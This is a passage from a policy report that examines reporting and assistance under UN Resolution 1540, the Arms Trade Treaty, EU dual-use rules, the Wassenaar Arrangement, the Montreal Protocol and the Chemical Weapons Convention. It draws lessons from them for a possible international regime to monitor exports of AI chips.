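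The experts' work also changed the numbers. Some of the "new" measures were laws from before 2010 that the earlier matrices had missed. The experts also removed some marks because they read the laws more strictly. The number of states with rules on accounting for the production and use of biological materials fell from at least 62 in 2011 to 52 in 2016, but nothing in the review suggests that ten governments had repealed their laws. Changes between reviews therefore reflect a mix of new legislation, better searching and stricter reading, and the totals alone are not enough to separate these causes.

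### What a matrix cannot show

A matrix doesn't account for a country's circumstances. Every state's matrix had the same fields in 2016, when one UN regional group had about 500 civil nuclear facilities and another had four. Regions that use less nuclear energy have fewer measures for nuclear materials, which may be sensible. But a country with no nuclear industry can still be a convenient place to re-export from, and according to the review, a state's industrial capacity is a poor guide to its role in trade. Singapore's role in the chip trade is a good example.

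All fields also count equally, whatever the risk. The Stimson Center says the Committee has been unable to develop a systematic way to assess risks, so governments tend to start with what they already care about or with whatever help is easiest to get. A small state might use a donated radiation scanner to improve its border record while leaving its free-trade zone without inspectors. In 2011 the Council asked the Committee to consider producing a technical guide to implementation, but no guide appeared.

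A 1540-style matrix for AI chips would have made Malaysia's controls look stronger than they were. It would have recorded the country's trade law, permits and penalties, but none of the 1540 matrix's 16 subjects on borders and exports covers whether the government knows who imports the goods. The matrix also has no field for how many licences officials refused or how many sites they inspected. Negotiators who copied it would need to add fields for these figures, and governments would have to supply the numbers, because they rarely appear in published laws.

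Outsiders can fill part of this gap by visiting. Between 2011 and April 2016 the Committee made 21 visits to states that had invited it, and the experts used them to find gaps and plan assistance. States have occasionally reviewed each other too, as Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan did in 2017. But these visits and reviews depend on an invitation, so a government that knows smugglers use its port can avoid scrutiny by not inviting anyone.

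### Matching requests with offers

A state that wants help writes to the Committee describing what it needs. The experts add the request to a consolidated list, and the Committee posts a short summary on its website if the state agrees. Governments and organisations that have registered as providers can then respond. The Committee calls this "matchmaking". It has no programme budget of its own, so it can introduce the two sides but cannot make either act.

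By April 2016, 56 states had asked for help through this system, 22 of them in the Asia-Pacific region and 17 in Africa. The requests from Asia-Pacific and Eastern Europe mostly concerned export and border controls, training and equipment. Many African governments asked for help with everything the resolution covers.

In the five years to April 2016, 15 states requested assistance and the Committee recorded 51 positive responses. According to the UN Security Council's review, most of these responses did not address the specific request, and a third either pointed to a project already under way or depended on finding more money. Only 8 of the 47 states registered as providers had responded to another state's request, compared with 8 of the 16 international organisations. The review does not give the number of requests that ended in a finished project.

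Part of the trouble lay with the requests, many of which providers said were too vague or technically weak to consider. The Committee had published a template in 2007, but few states used it. Weak institutions often struggle to specify what they need. A ministry that has never run a licensing office may not know whether it needs a lawyer, a database or a list of goods, so it asks for "capacity-building" and gets no useful answer. Some governments that did receive offers could not take them up.

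Face-to-face meetings were more promising. In April 2016 the African Union and the Committee brought 12 of the 16 African states that had requested help to Addis Ababa to meet potential providers, with time for private talks. It was the first such meeting, 12 years after the resolution. Providers could ask governments to explain their requests, which a summary on a website does not allow.

Funding was also short. A UN trust fund that supports this work had received $7.6 million by 2016, or about $136,000 for each state that had ever asked for assistance. Most of it paid for visits, meetings and other outreach. The Committee's experts helped Congo, Malawi and Zambia draft their national reports and five states write action plans. By August 2025, 48 states had submitted such plans, up from 23 in the spring of 2016. More than half of the early plans came from members of the Organization for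 Security and Cooperation in Europe, which helps its members write them.

Producing documents evidently takes only modest help. A first step towards finding out whether ports and licensing offices then worked better would be to trace each request for assistance to an actual project. *Match or Mismatch?* (Cupitt and Vecellio, 2019) takes this approach for border and export controls, comparing the formal requests with the assistance projects and programmes that existed.

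Non-governmental organisations do some of the work that the Committee cannot. In a Stimson pilot project, lawyers and students drafted model trade laws without charge, mainly for Caribbean countries. VERTIC, a London-based group that works on treaty verification, has produced legislative toolkits. A ministry can adapt a model law quickly, but the country's parliament must still pass it and its officials must apply it.

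### Deadlock in the Committee

The Committee needs its members' agreement to plan its work, and they have agreed on less since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At the August 2025 briefing, Denmark and Slovenia complained that the Committee had been unable to adopt a programme of work for that year. The chair, Panama's ambassador, asked members to fill the vacant posts in the Group of Experts. The Committee had 33 requests for assistance from 24 states before it.

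The United States accused Russia of keeping the experts away from training and conferences, especially Western-sponsored ones, and accused China of blocking the work programme with false claims about how export controls affect trade. China rejected the charge and called for an end to restrictions on peaceful technology for developing countries. Russia argued that the Committee should not oversee states and should keep strictly to its mandate. Pakistan warned against export control groups becoming cartels, according to the United Nations.

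A system for AI chips would face the same dispute immediately, because China is the main target of the American chip controls. If China and the United States could each block help for Malaysia or Indonesia in a committee, either might do so for reasons unrelated to the country that asked. There is therefore a strong case for assigning the work to a body with its own budget and a standing mandate, although both governments would also have to agree to create it.

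The Committee had already lost time to the pandemic. According to United Nations records, it took part in 88 outreach events in 2013, but only 19 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, nearly all of them online. Its training courses for national contacts stopped for four years and resumed in 2024 with one for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. South Korea, which had helped pay for some of the Committee's activities, suggested at the briefing that members consider whether the matrix, last revised in 2017, still suits current technology.

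### American and European programmes

Donors deliver much of their export control assistance outside the Committee's system. The best-known programme, the US State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security programme (EXBS), provides legal advisers who help governments draft control laws, trains licensing and customs officers, and supplies inspection equipment. Its annual budget has typically been tens of millions of dollars, more than the UN trust fund had collected in total by 2016. Under the European Union's Partner-to-Partner programme, licensing and customs officials from member states advise their counterparts abroad.

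This help is worth more to a weak ministry than a listed request because it brings people and money, but donors decide where it goes. The 2016 review found that the programmes the Committee knew of were concentrated in a few countries, while many developing states that had asked for help received little. Donors often did not tell the Committee about their work, even in countries that had made formal requests. Two donors could therefore train the same customs officers while a neighbouring country waited for help.

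Donors can easily count courses, scanners and draft laws, but finding out whether a trained customs officer later stopped a shipment that would otherwise have got through is much harder. The US Government Accountability Office raised this problem in *U.S. Efforts to Combat Nuclear Networks Need Better Data on Proliferation Risks and Program Results* (2007). A better evaluation would compare licence refusals, inspections and seizures before and after the help. It would also use test shipments to see what officials miss, because seizure counts alone are ambiguous.

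Voluntary help can also stop suddenly. The US Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) program draws on the American foreign aid budget, most of which the Trump administration froze for a review in January 2025. Governments that had planned a new licensing system around American advisers had no legal claim to them, but their own duty under resolution 1540 did not change.

### Why states adopt export controls

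Stinnett, Early and colleagues (2011), in *Complying by Denying*, compared the export control systems of some 30 countries and tested whether governments' capacity or their incentives explained why some systems were more complete than others. Their results mainly favoured capacity, which supports Chayes and Chayes. But with so few countries, a handful of unusual cases can change the result. Capacity is also difficult to separate from other factors, because countries with skilled civil services tend to be rich, to make sensitive technology themselves and to have close ties with Washington, any of which might lead them to adopt controls.

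The much broader Peddling Peril Index, produced by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, ranks 200 countries and territories on their international commitments, legislation, ability to monitor trade, ability to stop the financing of weapons programmes, and enforcement. Unlike the matrices, it gives more points for enforcement than for legislation, and it draws on evidence such as known smuggling cases. The institute relies largely on public information, so a government that publishes its prosecutions will look better than one that keeps them secret. The institute also chooses the weights itself. The ranking can suggest where controls are weak, but a change in a country's rank does not show what caused it.

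Malaysia's history fits an explanation based on incentives better than one based on capacity. It had little security to gain from export controls and potentially a lot of trade to lose. It had a functioning civil service in 2004, and the Khan affair had shown what could happen without controls, yet it did not pass a comprehensive law until 2010. It seems to have acted then mainly because of promised political and economic rewards, especially from the United States, together with new political leadership. Its government has comparable reasons to act on AI chips now.

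The fear of losing trade is common enough that the State Department commissioned a study of it. *Assessing the Economic Impact of Adopting Strategic Trade Controls* (Jones and Karreth, 2010) examined the claim that controls on high technology hold back economic growth. A trade ministry might reasonably want evidence from someone other than the government urging it to adopt the controls. It would also want evidence about its own industry, since an effect that is small for the whole economy could be large for data centres in Johor.

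None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of assistance, because donors do not choose countries at random. Suppose 20 states each have 60 of the 156 border and export measures. Ten of them are already debating a new trade law, ask for help with it and receive it. Five years later those ten have 100 measures each, while the other ten have 65. The helped states are 35 measures ahead, but if the new laws would have passed anyway and added 30 measures, the assistance added only 5. Comparisons can also understate the effect. If donors choose the ports with the worst smuggling, the countries they help may still look worse than others afterwards, even if the help did a great deal of good.

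When donors have more suitable requests than money, they could learn more about the effects of their assistance by using a lottery. If 24 states were waiting, donors could draw 12 to receive help first and help the rest two years later, comparing licence decisions, inspections and the results of test shipments between the two groups before the second group starts. Groups of 12 would reveal only large effects, and donors with urgent worries about one port would not want to leave its place in the queue to chance. They could instead start with the countries that worry them most and draw lots among customs posts or licensing offices within each country, which would also give them more units to compare.

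## The Arms Trade Treaty and other regimes that report on export licences

The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013, requires its members to report, whereas Resolution 1540 only requests reports. The treaty covers conventional weapons, from warships to rifles, and obliges members to assess the risk of serious abuses before they approve an export. It took effect in December 2014 and had 118 members in August 2026. Members have had to report their arms exports and imports every year since 2016, so there is a long record of how governments respond to a binding duty.

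### What members must report and what help they can expect

Under Article 13, each member has a year after joining to send the treaty's secretariat a first report on its laws, list of controlled goods and administrative measures. It must report new measures "when appropriate". By 31 May each year, it must also report the previous year's exports and imports. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) reproduces the text of this annual duty, under which governments may report either "authorized or actual" transfers and leave out "commercially sensitive or national security information".

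Governments can report either authorised or actual transfers, which makes their reports hard to compare. A licence for 1,000 rifles may lead to a shipment of 1,000, 600 or none, so readers can't add two countries' figures together without knowing which kind each used. Governments also don't have to report the licences they refused, the sites they inspected or the people they prosecuted, so even a perfect filing record would reveal little about enforcement.

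Article 16 lets a member ask for legal, technical or financial help, and adds that each member "in a position to do so shall provide such assistance, upon request". This duty is binding, but each government decides whether it is in a position to help, and the article sets no amount or deadline. If Ghana asked Germany for a licensing database and Germany declined, Ghana would struggle to show that Germany had broken the treaty. The article also requires members to set up a trust fund but only encourages them to pay into it, so members must report without any guarantee of help.

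### Filing rates since 2015

The table gives the secretariat's figures for annual reports, which Nijs (2026) presented in August in *Status of Reporting*. Only the secretariat and other members can read confidential reports.

| Year covered | Reports due | Filed by August 2026 | Filing rate at the first conference after the deadline | Filing rate by August 2026 | Confidential share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
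| 2015 | 61 | 53 | 72% | 87% | 8% |
| 2016 | 75 | 59 | 63% | 79% | 12% |
| 2017 | 89 | 67 | 54% | 75% | 15% |
| 2018 | 92 | 72 | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| 2019 | 97 | 75 | not given | 77% | 29% |
| 2020 | 105 | 79 | 54% | 75% | 35% |
| 2021 | 110 | 80 | 57% | 73% | 34% |
| 2022 | 110 | 80 | 58% | 73% | 33% |
| 2023 | 112 | 81 | 57% | 72% | 30% |
| 2024 | 113 | 78 | 64% | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | 115 | 70 | 61% | 61% | 30% |

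The drop from 87 to 61 per cent overstates the decline, because governments have had ten years to send late reports for 2015 but only three months for 2025. Measured at the same stage each year, the reporting rate fell from 72 to 54 per cent over the first three years and has since stayed between 54 and 64 per cent.

New members account for much of the difference in reporting rates between early and recent years. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) gives a rate for 2024 of 68 per cent as of March 2026, but 83 per cent among the 61 states that had already had to report for 2015. This implies that about half of the other 52 states had filed. Many of the newer members had no established control system when they joined. States that start filing tend to continue. Of the 53 that reported for 2015, 49 also reported for 2023.

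The submission rate is higher for first reports, with 94 of the 116 due submitted, or 81 per cent. Nijs gives the rate as 85 per cent, which does not match these counts. Both figures are below the 96 per cent under resolution 1540, where governments have had ten more years to submit first reports. The first reports are also going out of date. More than half are over nine years old, and governments have updated only eight.

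### Which states do not file

In October 2025, Stohl and Bramlett found that 41 of the 113 states due to report for 2024 had not done so, including 23 that had never filed an annual report. The United Nations classes 17 of those 23 as least developed countries, small island developing states or both. Twelve of the 23 are in Africa and six are in the Americas. Some, including Guinea, Grenada and Saint Lucia, had missed all ten years of reporting. Two of the 23, the Central African Republic and Togo, filed for the first time in 2026, according to *Agenda Item 6* (2026), a statement by Control Arms, the campaign group whose ATT Monitor assesses the reports each year.

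The other 18 states, including Austria, Estonia, Hungary and France, had reported before but were late for 2024. France, one of the world's largest arms exporters, evidently had the data, because it gives its own parliament an annual report that includes refused licences.

### Staff, secrecy and the lack of penalties

Governments often attribute missing reports to a lack of staff. The Stimson Center's *ATT Reporting Challenges* (2022) lists the problems they described, including too little time, too few people, poor data systems and weak coordination between agencies. The Center's *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges* (2025) concludes that a lack of resources and capacity underlies many of the other difficulties. Poor and small countries make up a high share of those that have never filed, which supports this conclusion. Even Paraguay, which has digital systems for tracing weapons from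 import to final user, has trouble combining records from different institutions and reconciling its licence data with customs data.

Five least developed countries (Benin, Lesotho, Madagascar, Senegal and Sierra Leone) filed their Arms Trade Treaty reports for 2024 on time, while Germany and the United Kingdom were late. A government that traded no arms can file a "nil" report by ticking two boxes, as Madagascar and Sierra Leone did. It still has to ask the army, police and customs whether they imported anything, so having no trade reduces the paperwork more than the coordination.

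Fear of public disclosure is a weaker explanation for not reporting at all, because a government can file confidentially. It might still worry about neighbours that are members, since they can read confidential reports. For first reports, secrecy seems to matter little even to the states that choose it. The Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025) found that at least 83 per cent of the states with confidential first reports had publicly described their arms transfer controls in reports under a separate UN programme on small arms.

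Information on actual transfers is more sensitive. Of the 50 public reports for 2024, 15 left out commercial or security information, and at least five of those omitted details of exports to Ukraine. China and Brazil kept their whole reports confidential. The secretariat's figures show that confidential annual reporting stopped rising after 2020, although Wilton Park's *Transparency and reporting, and use of information* (2026) describes a consistent trend towards confidential reporting.

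Allowing confidential reports may also lead governments to submit reports they otherwise would not. Paraguay published its early reports, then fell four years behind and filed the overdue ones confidentially. The Philippines and the Bahamas also chose confidentiality for their first reports. But researchers cannot check these reports against those of other countries.

Article 13 sets no penalty for failing to report. In 2026 the working group recommended that members restate their expectation that everyone file promptly, and that states with difficulties use the available assistance. Its chair had invited governments in March to suggest new ways to promote reporting, but none did. Because no member faces penalties, we cannot tell from the figures how many more would file if there were any. Penalties would probably work best on countries like France, which can file but sometimes does so late,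 and less well on countries whose ministries have no records.

Better software is unlikely to solve the problem either. Governments used the secretariat's online form for only about 8 per cent of the 2025 reports. The 20 members who answered a survey preferred documents they could edit offline, and nearly all said Excel templates would help. A chip treaty could easily provide a spreadsheet with last year's figures filled in, but some ministries would probably return it unchanged.

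### How much the reports reveal

The ATT Monitor calls an annual report "meaningfully transparent" if it is public, separates types of weapon, names the trading partners, distinguishes authorised from actual transfers, and gives either the number of items or their value. Only 26 states, or 23 per cent of those due to report, met this standard for 2024, according to the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026). This was the lowest share on record. For 2015, almost half of the reports met the standard. Filing rates have held fairly steady in recent years, but the public now gets less information from the reports.

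Researchers at the launch also added up the public reports for 2024 and found about 500,000 exports of major weapons but only 30,000 imports. They attributed the gap to large importers that have not joined the treaty. Reports on AI chips would have the same problem, because exports can be compared with imports only if both countries report and count the same thing. If Taiwan reported licences and Malaysia reported deliveries, the difference might be smuggled chips or orders that had not shipped.

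### What the trust fund has achieved

Members created the voluntary trust fund in 2016, and 30 governments had paid in about $13.7 million by July 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Report on the Work of the ATT Voluntary Trust Fund (VTF)* (2026). Japan, Finland and Germany gave 61 per cent of it. The fund has received roughly $1.4 million a year, far less than the US State Department's export control programme, and contributions are falling. For 2026 it received 34 applications and provisionally approved 13.

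Governments apply for project grants, usually with a partner such as a research institute, a UN body or a campaign group. An approved project receives about $96,000 on average and lasts just over a year. Recipients have drafted laws, compiled lists of controlled goods, trained officials, built record-keeping systems and bought machines to mark or destroy weapons. Agreeing the terms of a grant can take more than six months. Some banks have blocked transfers because the payment details mentioned "arms trade".

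The secretariat found that results lasted best where a project had created a national authority or a standing reporting procedure, and worst where everything depended on one official. It recommends naming two contacts in each government. This would cost almost nothing and work just as well for a small ministry dealing with chips.

Roughly four in five of the 48 states that the fund has supported have filed a first report, and about half have filed annual reports. These figures are not directly comparable with the treaty's filing rates, because the ATT Conference of States Parties' *Terms of Reference for the ATT Voluntary Trust Fund* (2026) also allow grants to states that have not yet joined the treaty and so have no duty to report.

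A fairer comparison leaves them out. The secretariat lists the projects that had a partner organisation, about seven in ten, and Stohl and Bramlett list the members that had filed by October 2025. Combining the two lists and excluding withdrawn projects gives the following result.

| Members due to report | Filed every annual report | Filed some | Filed none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 with a partnered project | 17 (55%) | 7 (23%) | 7 (23%) |
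| 82 others | 50 (61%) | 16 (20%) | 16 (20%) |

The two groups file at similar rates. The grants may have made no difference, or they may have helped weaker states catch up with stronger ones. The comparison is rough, because the second group may include states that ran projects without a partner, some projects began only in 2024 or 2025, and many had nothing to do with reporting. Individual cases are discouraging, though. Ghana had projects in 2017, 2018 and 2020 but had not filed an annual report by October 2025. Togo had projects in 2017 and 2019 and first filed in 2026.

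There is no evidence on whether recipients refuse risky exports more often. The secretariat counts more than 5,000 people trained, over 5,000 weapons destroyed and more than 15 laws and regulations drafted or amended. It gives no figures for licence refusals, and the treaty doesn't require states to include them in their annual reports.

### Licence data in the European Union

Most European Union members have established licensing offices, so lack of staff should be less of an obstacle there. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, requires the European Commission to publish an annual report and member states to supply the information for it. The report must cover the number and value of licences by type of item and destination, the licences refused, the staffing of licensing offices, and infringements and penalties. It would therefore contain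 much more information about enforcement than an Arms Trade Treaty report does.

The figures have been slow to appear. National offices recorded licences in different ways, and the Commission issued guidelines on collecting the data only in January 2024. A year later it published licence figures for 2022. A chip report with that delay would have described sales of the A100 when Nvidia's customers were starting to receive the B200, two generations later.

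Licence data also omit much trade. Exporters can send many dual-use goods to close partners such as Japan and the United States under a general authorisation, without applying for each sale. Most dual-use goods can also move between EU countries without a licence, so a trader could buy servers in Germany and move them to another member state without adding to the licence figures. A register of chips would have to record those movements separately.

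Readers cannot reliably pick out AI chips from the published totals because the EU's control list puts electronics in one broad category and computers in another, and each covers many products besides AI hardware. The regulation does require separate data on cyber-surveillance tools, including the number of applications by item and destination and the decision on each application. EU lawmakers could add the same requirement for AI chips above a stated computing power. Licensing offices already have the applications, so this would be easier than asking Malaysia to report imports it has never recorded.

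### Refusal notices under the Wassenaar Arrangement

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, try to warn each other confidentially about buyers they have just turned down. Totals published two years late cannot provide this warning. The arrangement is a political commitment, so a member that fails to send a warning breaks no law.

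For ordinary dual-use goods, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement report refused exports to non-members in summary form twice a year. For more sensitive goods, they report each refusal individually, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. Another member may still approve the sale, but if it approves an essentially identical sale of the more sensitive goods within three years of the refusal, it is supposed to notify the others. The EU has made a similar practice binding on its own members, which must consult the country that refused the licence before approving such a sale.

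Suppose Japan refuses to license 500 servers for a trader who then applies in South Korea. A notice from Tokyo would let a Korean official ask why the first application failed. But if the trader applied in Malaysia or Singapore, neither government would receive the notice, because they are not members of the arrangement. The exchange leaves out the countries where American officials are most worried about diversion. China is not a member either.

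The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, and Russia is a member. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia has blocked most proposals for new controls, so other members have used their national laws to control quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. In September 2025 the European Commission added such items, along with some advanced chips, to the EU's common list. The American thresholds for AI chips have never been on the Wassenaar list, so members have no agreed duty to share licence refusals based on them.

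A separate system for sharing refusals of chip export licences could avoid these limits if it admitted the main re-exporting countries and let a majority of members update the list of chips. Governments would have to decide whether to include China. Telling Beijing which Chinese buyers had failed to get a licence would also reveal which foreign companies had tried to sell to them.

### Trade secrets in a report on chip licences

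Chip sellers have a legitimate interest in hiding their customers and order sizes from competitors, and removing names from the published data may not be enough to protect this information. Suppose a country licenses 10,000 chips in a year, 8,000 for company A, 1,500 for company B and 500 for company C, and publishes only the total. Company B can subtract its own 1,500 and conclude that A bought at most 8,500, which is only about 6 per cent above the true number. EU members have the same problem when one exporter dominates a category, and the dual-use regulation requires them to consider commercial sensitivity when they supply their data.

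Statistics offices normally deal with this by combining small groups or delaying publication. A chip treaty could do the same with its public figures and give licensing officials the buyers' names and the chips' serial numbers in a confidential annex. The numbers of refusals and inspections usually reveal less and could stay public.

The Arms Trade Treaty lets a government keep its entire report confidential, even if it is worried about only one sale. It would be better to let governments withhold individual entries and require them to mark each omission. Sweden already does this voluntarily, writing "classified" where it withholds a number, value or trading partner. Australia and Denmark left the number of items blank for some exports to Ukraine, and readers can't tell whether an unexplained blank means the figure was withheld or was missing from the records.

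## The ozone and chemical weapons treaties: reporting with funded help

Two older treaties have offered their members more organised help with their duties than the Arms Trade Treaty, whose members depend largely on a small voluntary fund. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a fund pays for government offices in developing countries that collect data on ozone-depleting chemicals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lawyers have helped governments draft the laws they need to make companies declare what they produce.

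### The yearly ozone report

Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol requires each member to report how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported, exported and destroyed in a year, and how much it used as feedstock, which is raw material for other products. The report is due nine months after the year ends, on 30 September, though members have encouraged each other to file by 30 June. The Ozone Secretariat, a UN office in Nairobi, uses the figures to calculate each country's consumption:

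consumption = production + imports − exports

Production here excludes feedstock and anything destroyed. Most members make none of these chemicals, so their reports mainly cover imports. A 1997 amendment required members to license this trade, so an official can add up the licences and check the total with customs and the few firms that sell refrigerants. Malaysia has therefore reported its refrigerant imports to the Secretariat every year, but its trade minister could not say in December 2026 who was importing AI chips.

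Exporters' reports help importing countries too. The 52 members that reported exports for 2024 named the destination of 99 per cent of them by weight, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). In May 2026 the Secretariat sent the 161 destination countries the totals that exporters had reported shipping to them. Importers' reports are less complete. Of the 167 members that reported imports, only 96 named any source countries, and they covered 72 per cent of the weight.

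### From half the members to nearly all

An expert group on data reporting, made up of the ozone treaty's members, found that only about half the members reported fully in the early years, and that most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help. The Ozone Secretariat's 1991 report on members' filings had separate chapters on customs codes and data confidentiality. Customs codes matter because when one code covers many refrigerants, import records don't show how much of each arrived. Malaysia's codes for computers similarly don't distinguish AI servers from other machines.

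The members responded the same year, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision III/7*. They invited countries with reporting difficulties to tell the Secretariat, so that it could find a remedy. If the Secretariat estimated that a developing country used less than 0.3 kilograms per person, the government could meet its duty to report for 1986 by accepting the estimate in a letter, even if it had no records from that year.

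Data kept arriving late. Carola Bjorklund, president of the protocol's Implementation Committee, raised the delays when she opened the committee's meeting in April 1992, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Members have since filled every gap in the data for 1986 to 2023, and only Armenia's report for 2024 was still missing in August 2026.

| Year covered | Reports due | Filed by 30 June | Filed by 30 September | Filed by August 2026 |
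|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 197 | 133 (68%) | 190 (96%) | 197 (100%) |
| 2020 | 198 | 117 (59%) | 181 (91%) | 198 (100%) |
| 2022 | 198 | 109 (55%) | 175 (88%) | 198 (100%) |
| 2023 | 198 | 81 (41%) | 163 (82%) | 198 (100%) |
| 2024 | 198 | 74 (37%) | 170 (86%) | 197 (99%) |
| 2025 | 198 | 95 (48%) | deadline not yet reached | 136 (69%) |

Members have been less punctual in reporting since 2017. One likely reason is that many now also have to report hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. Even in the worst year in the table, 82 per cent of members reported on time, well above the best rate under the Arms Trade Treaty.

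### The fund and the committee

Governments created the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying, and they refill it every three years, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Most of the money pays to replace the chemicals in factories and workshops. A small part pays for national ozone offices, through grants starting at tens of thousands of dollars a year for the smallest countries. Such a grant is enough to employ someone whose job includes the yearly report, and the funding continues each year, whereas an Arms Trade Treaty project typically ends after little more than a year.

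In 1992 the members also agreed on a procedure for countries that break the rules. The Secretariat reports missing or suspicious data to the ten-member Implementation Committee. The committee asks the country to explain, then recommends a response to the yearly meeting of all members, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the protocol.

The usual response to a missing report is to name the country. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/8*, from November 2025, lists Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and Sao Tome and Principe as in non-compliance until their data for 2024 arrive. All but Armenia had filed by the following August. Iceland is rich, so a lack of money presumably doesn't explain its late report.

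The Secretariat also follows up on small errors. Eight members left cells blank in their forms for 2024, and each either confirmed that the blanks meant zero or sent a different form.

Governments seem fairly willing to report their own breaches because the first response is usually a question. Mali reported using almost four times its limit of HFCs in 2025. A government that expected a trade penalty might have hesitated to report that figure.

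Some governments revise such figures after the Secretariat asks about them. Uganda's limit for HFC consumption in 2024 was equivalent to 39,432 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It first reported 94,318 tonnes and later corrected this to 35,728. Mozambique's correction cut its figure almost by half, to 0.5 per cent below its limit. Eritrea's changed its figure from 17 tonnes above the limit to 4 tonnes below. These corrections may well be honest, because a single misclassified shipment can distort a small country's total. But the Secretariat has no inspectors, so it largely has to accept the new figures.

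### How much the ozone fund explains

The countries that the protocol classes as developing, most of which can draw on the fund, now file about as promptly as the rest. By late August 2026, 103 of the 147 developing countries had reported for 2025 (70 per cent), compared with 33 of the 51 others (65 per cent). Under the Arms Trade Treaty, the states that have never filed are mostly poor or small. The protocol's filing record is the best evidence from any of these treaties that steady funding can close the filing gap between rich and poor states. But nearly all the developing countries had access to similar help, so nobody knows how they would have reported without it.

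The fund also gave governments a reason to want good data, because a country that does not know how much refrigerant it uses will struggle to justify a project to replace it. Chayes and Chayes would credit the ozone officer's salary for the improvement, while Downs and colleagues would credit the project money. The filing rates are consistent with both explanations.

Members have sometimes tried to make other benefits conditional on reporting. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Tenth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group*, one speaker proposed granting essential-use exemptions only to countries that had submitted complete data on time.

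Trade restrictions on non-members probably explain why countries joined the Montreal Protocol better than why they reported. Article 4 limits trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined, and by 1992 members were telling the Secretariat how they applied it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1992). A country that imported all its refrigerant had a strong reason to join, but after joining it could normally report late and continue importing.

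Cheap substitutes made the limits easier to obey, which left governments with less to hide. But the substitutes did not help anyone count imports, so they cannot explain why countries that had no records in 1991 have them now.

Financial incentives can also distort reports. A country's consumption in certain base years determines its later limits, so its government gains from reporting a high starting figure. In August 2026 four members were asking to revise their HFC baselines, though they may have good reasons. A chip agreement that set national quotas from declared stocks would create the same incentive to report high figures.

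### CFC-11 and the emissions nobody reported

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, and the protocol banned it for nearly all uses worldwide from 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They estimated annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

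Scientists can work out emissions without asking any government, because sunlight destroys CFC-11 at a roughly known rate:

emissions = amount destroyed in the atmosphere + change in the amount in the air

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5.2 million tonnes of CFC-11 and about one part in 52, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. With no emissions, the total would fall by that amount. If it falls by only 40,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 60,000 tonnes. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so some emissions were expected even with no production, but the rise in emissions was a clue that production had resumed.

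In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace an increase in CFC-11 emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Eighteen Chinese foam companies had told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used the gas. China's government inspected foam factories and prosecuted some offenders, but disputed the scale of illegal production. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

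China had an ozone office and had received large grants from the fund to close its CFC plants, so a shortage of help with reporting does not explain the false total. National figures are the sum of what companies declare, which leaves out illegal production, so the Chinese government could have filed a report that matched its own records and was still wrong by thousands of tonnes. Even with air samples, it took about six years from the start of the increase to the first published finding, and researchers never located all of the source.

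A similar gap has since appeared for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. In 2024 the environmental group NRDC described a mismatch between reported emissions and measurements of the air. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the members responded in November 2025 by inviting the countries concerned to explain, on a voluntary basis, how they estimate their emissions, and to report how much HFC-23 they capture, store and destroy.

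Lawful production makes illegal production harder to notice. The protocol allows members to make phased-out chemicals for purposes such as feedstock, and they reported making almost 596,000 tonnes for such purposes in 2024. A factory that lawfully makes one of these chemicals could divert some of it to an illegal use, much as a data centre with lawful customers could rent some of its chips to a forbidden one. Members postponed decisions on feedstock at their November 2025 meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that covers the talks.

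Comparing declarations can also reveal discrepancies. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) reports that every year since 2014, developing countries as a group have reported producing more hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older family of refrigerants, than they consumed. The total surplus is about one and a half times their latest annual consumption. Exports to richer countries and unreported imports could each explain part of it, but investigators can't tell from these figures which country's number is wrong.

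### How a chemical weapons declaration is made

Governments that signed the Chemical Weapons Convention promised to destroy any chemical weapons they had and to declare industrial activity that could produce more. They report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention sorts the main chemicals into three schedules, from warfare agents such as sarin in Schedule 1 to chemicals with large civilian markets in Schedule 3.

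Phosgene, a First World War gas that industry now uses to make plastics, is in Schedule 3. If a plant makes more than 30 tonnes of it in a year, its government must declare the plant. The government can do this reliably only if a law makes the company hand over its production figures and penalises it for refusing. It needs a similar law to collect import and export data, and another to let OPCW inspectors into the plant.

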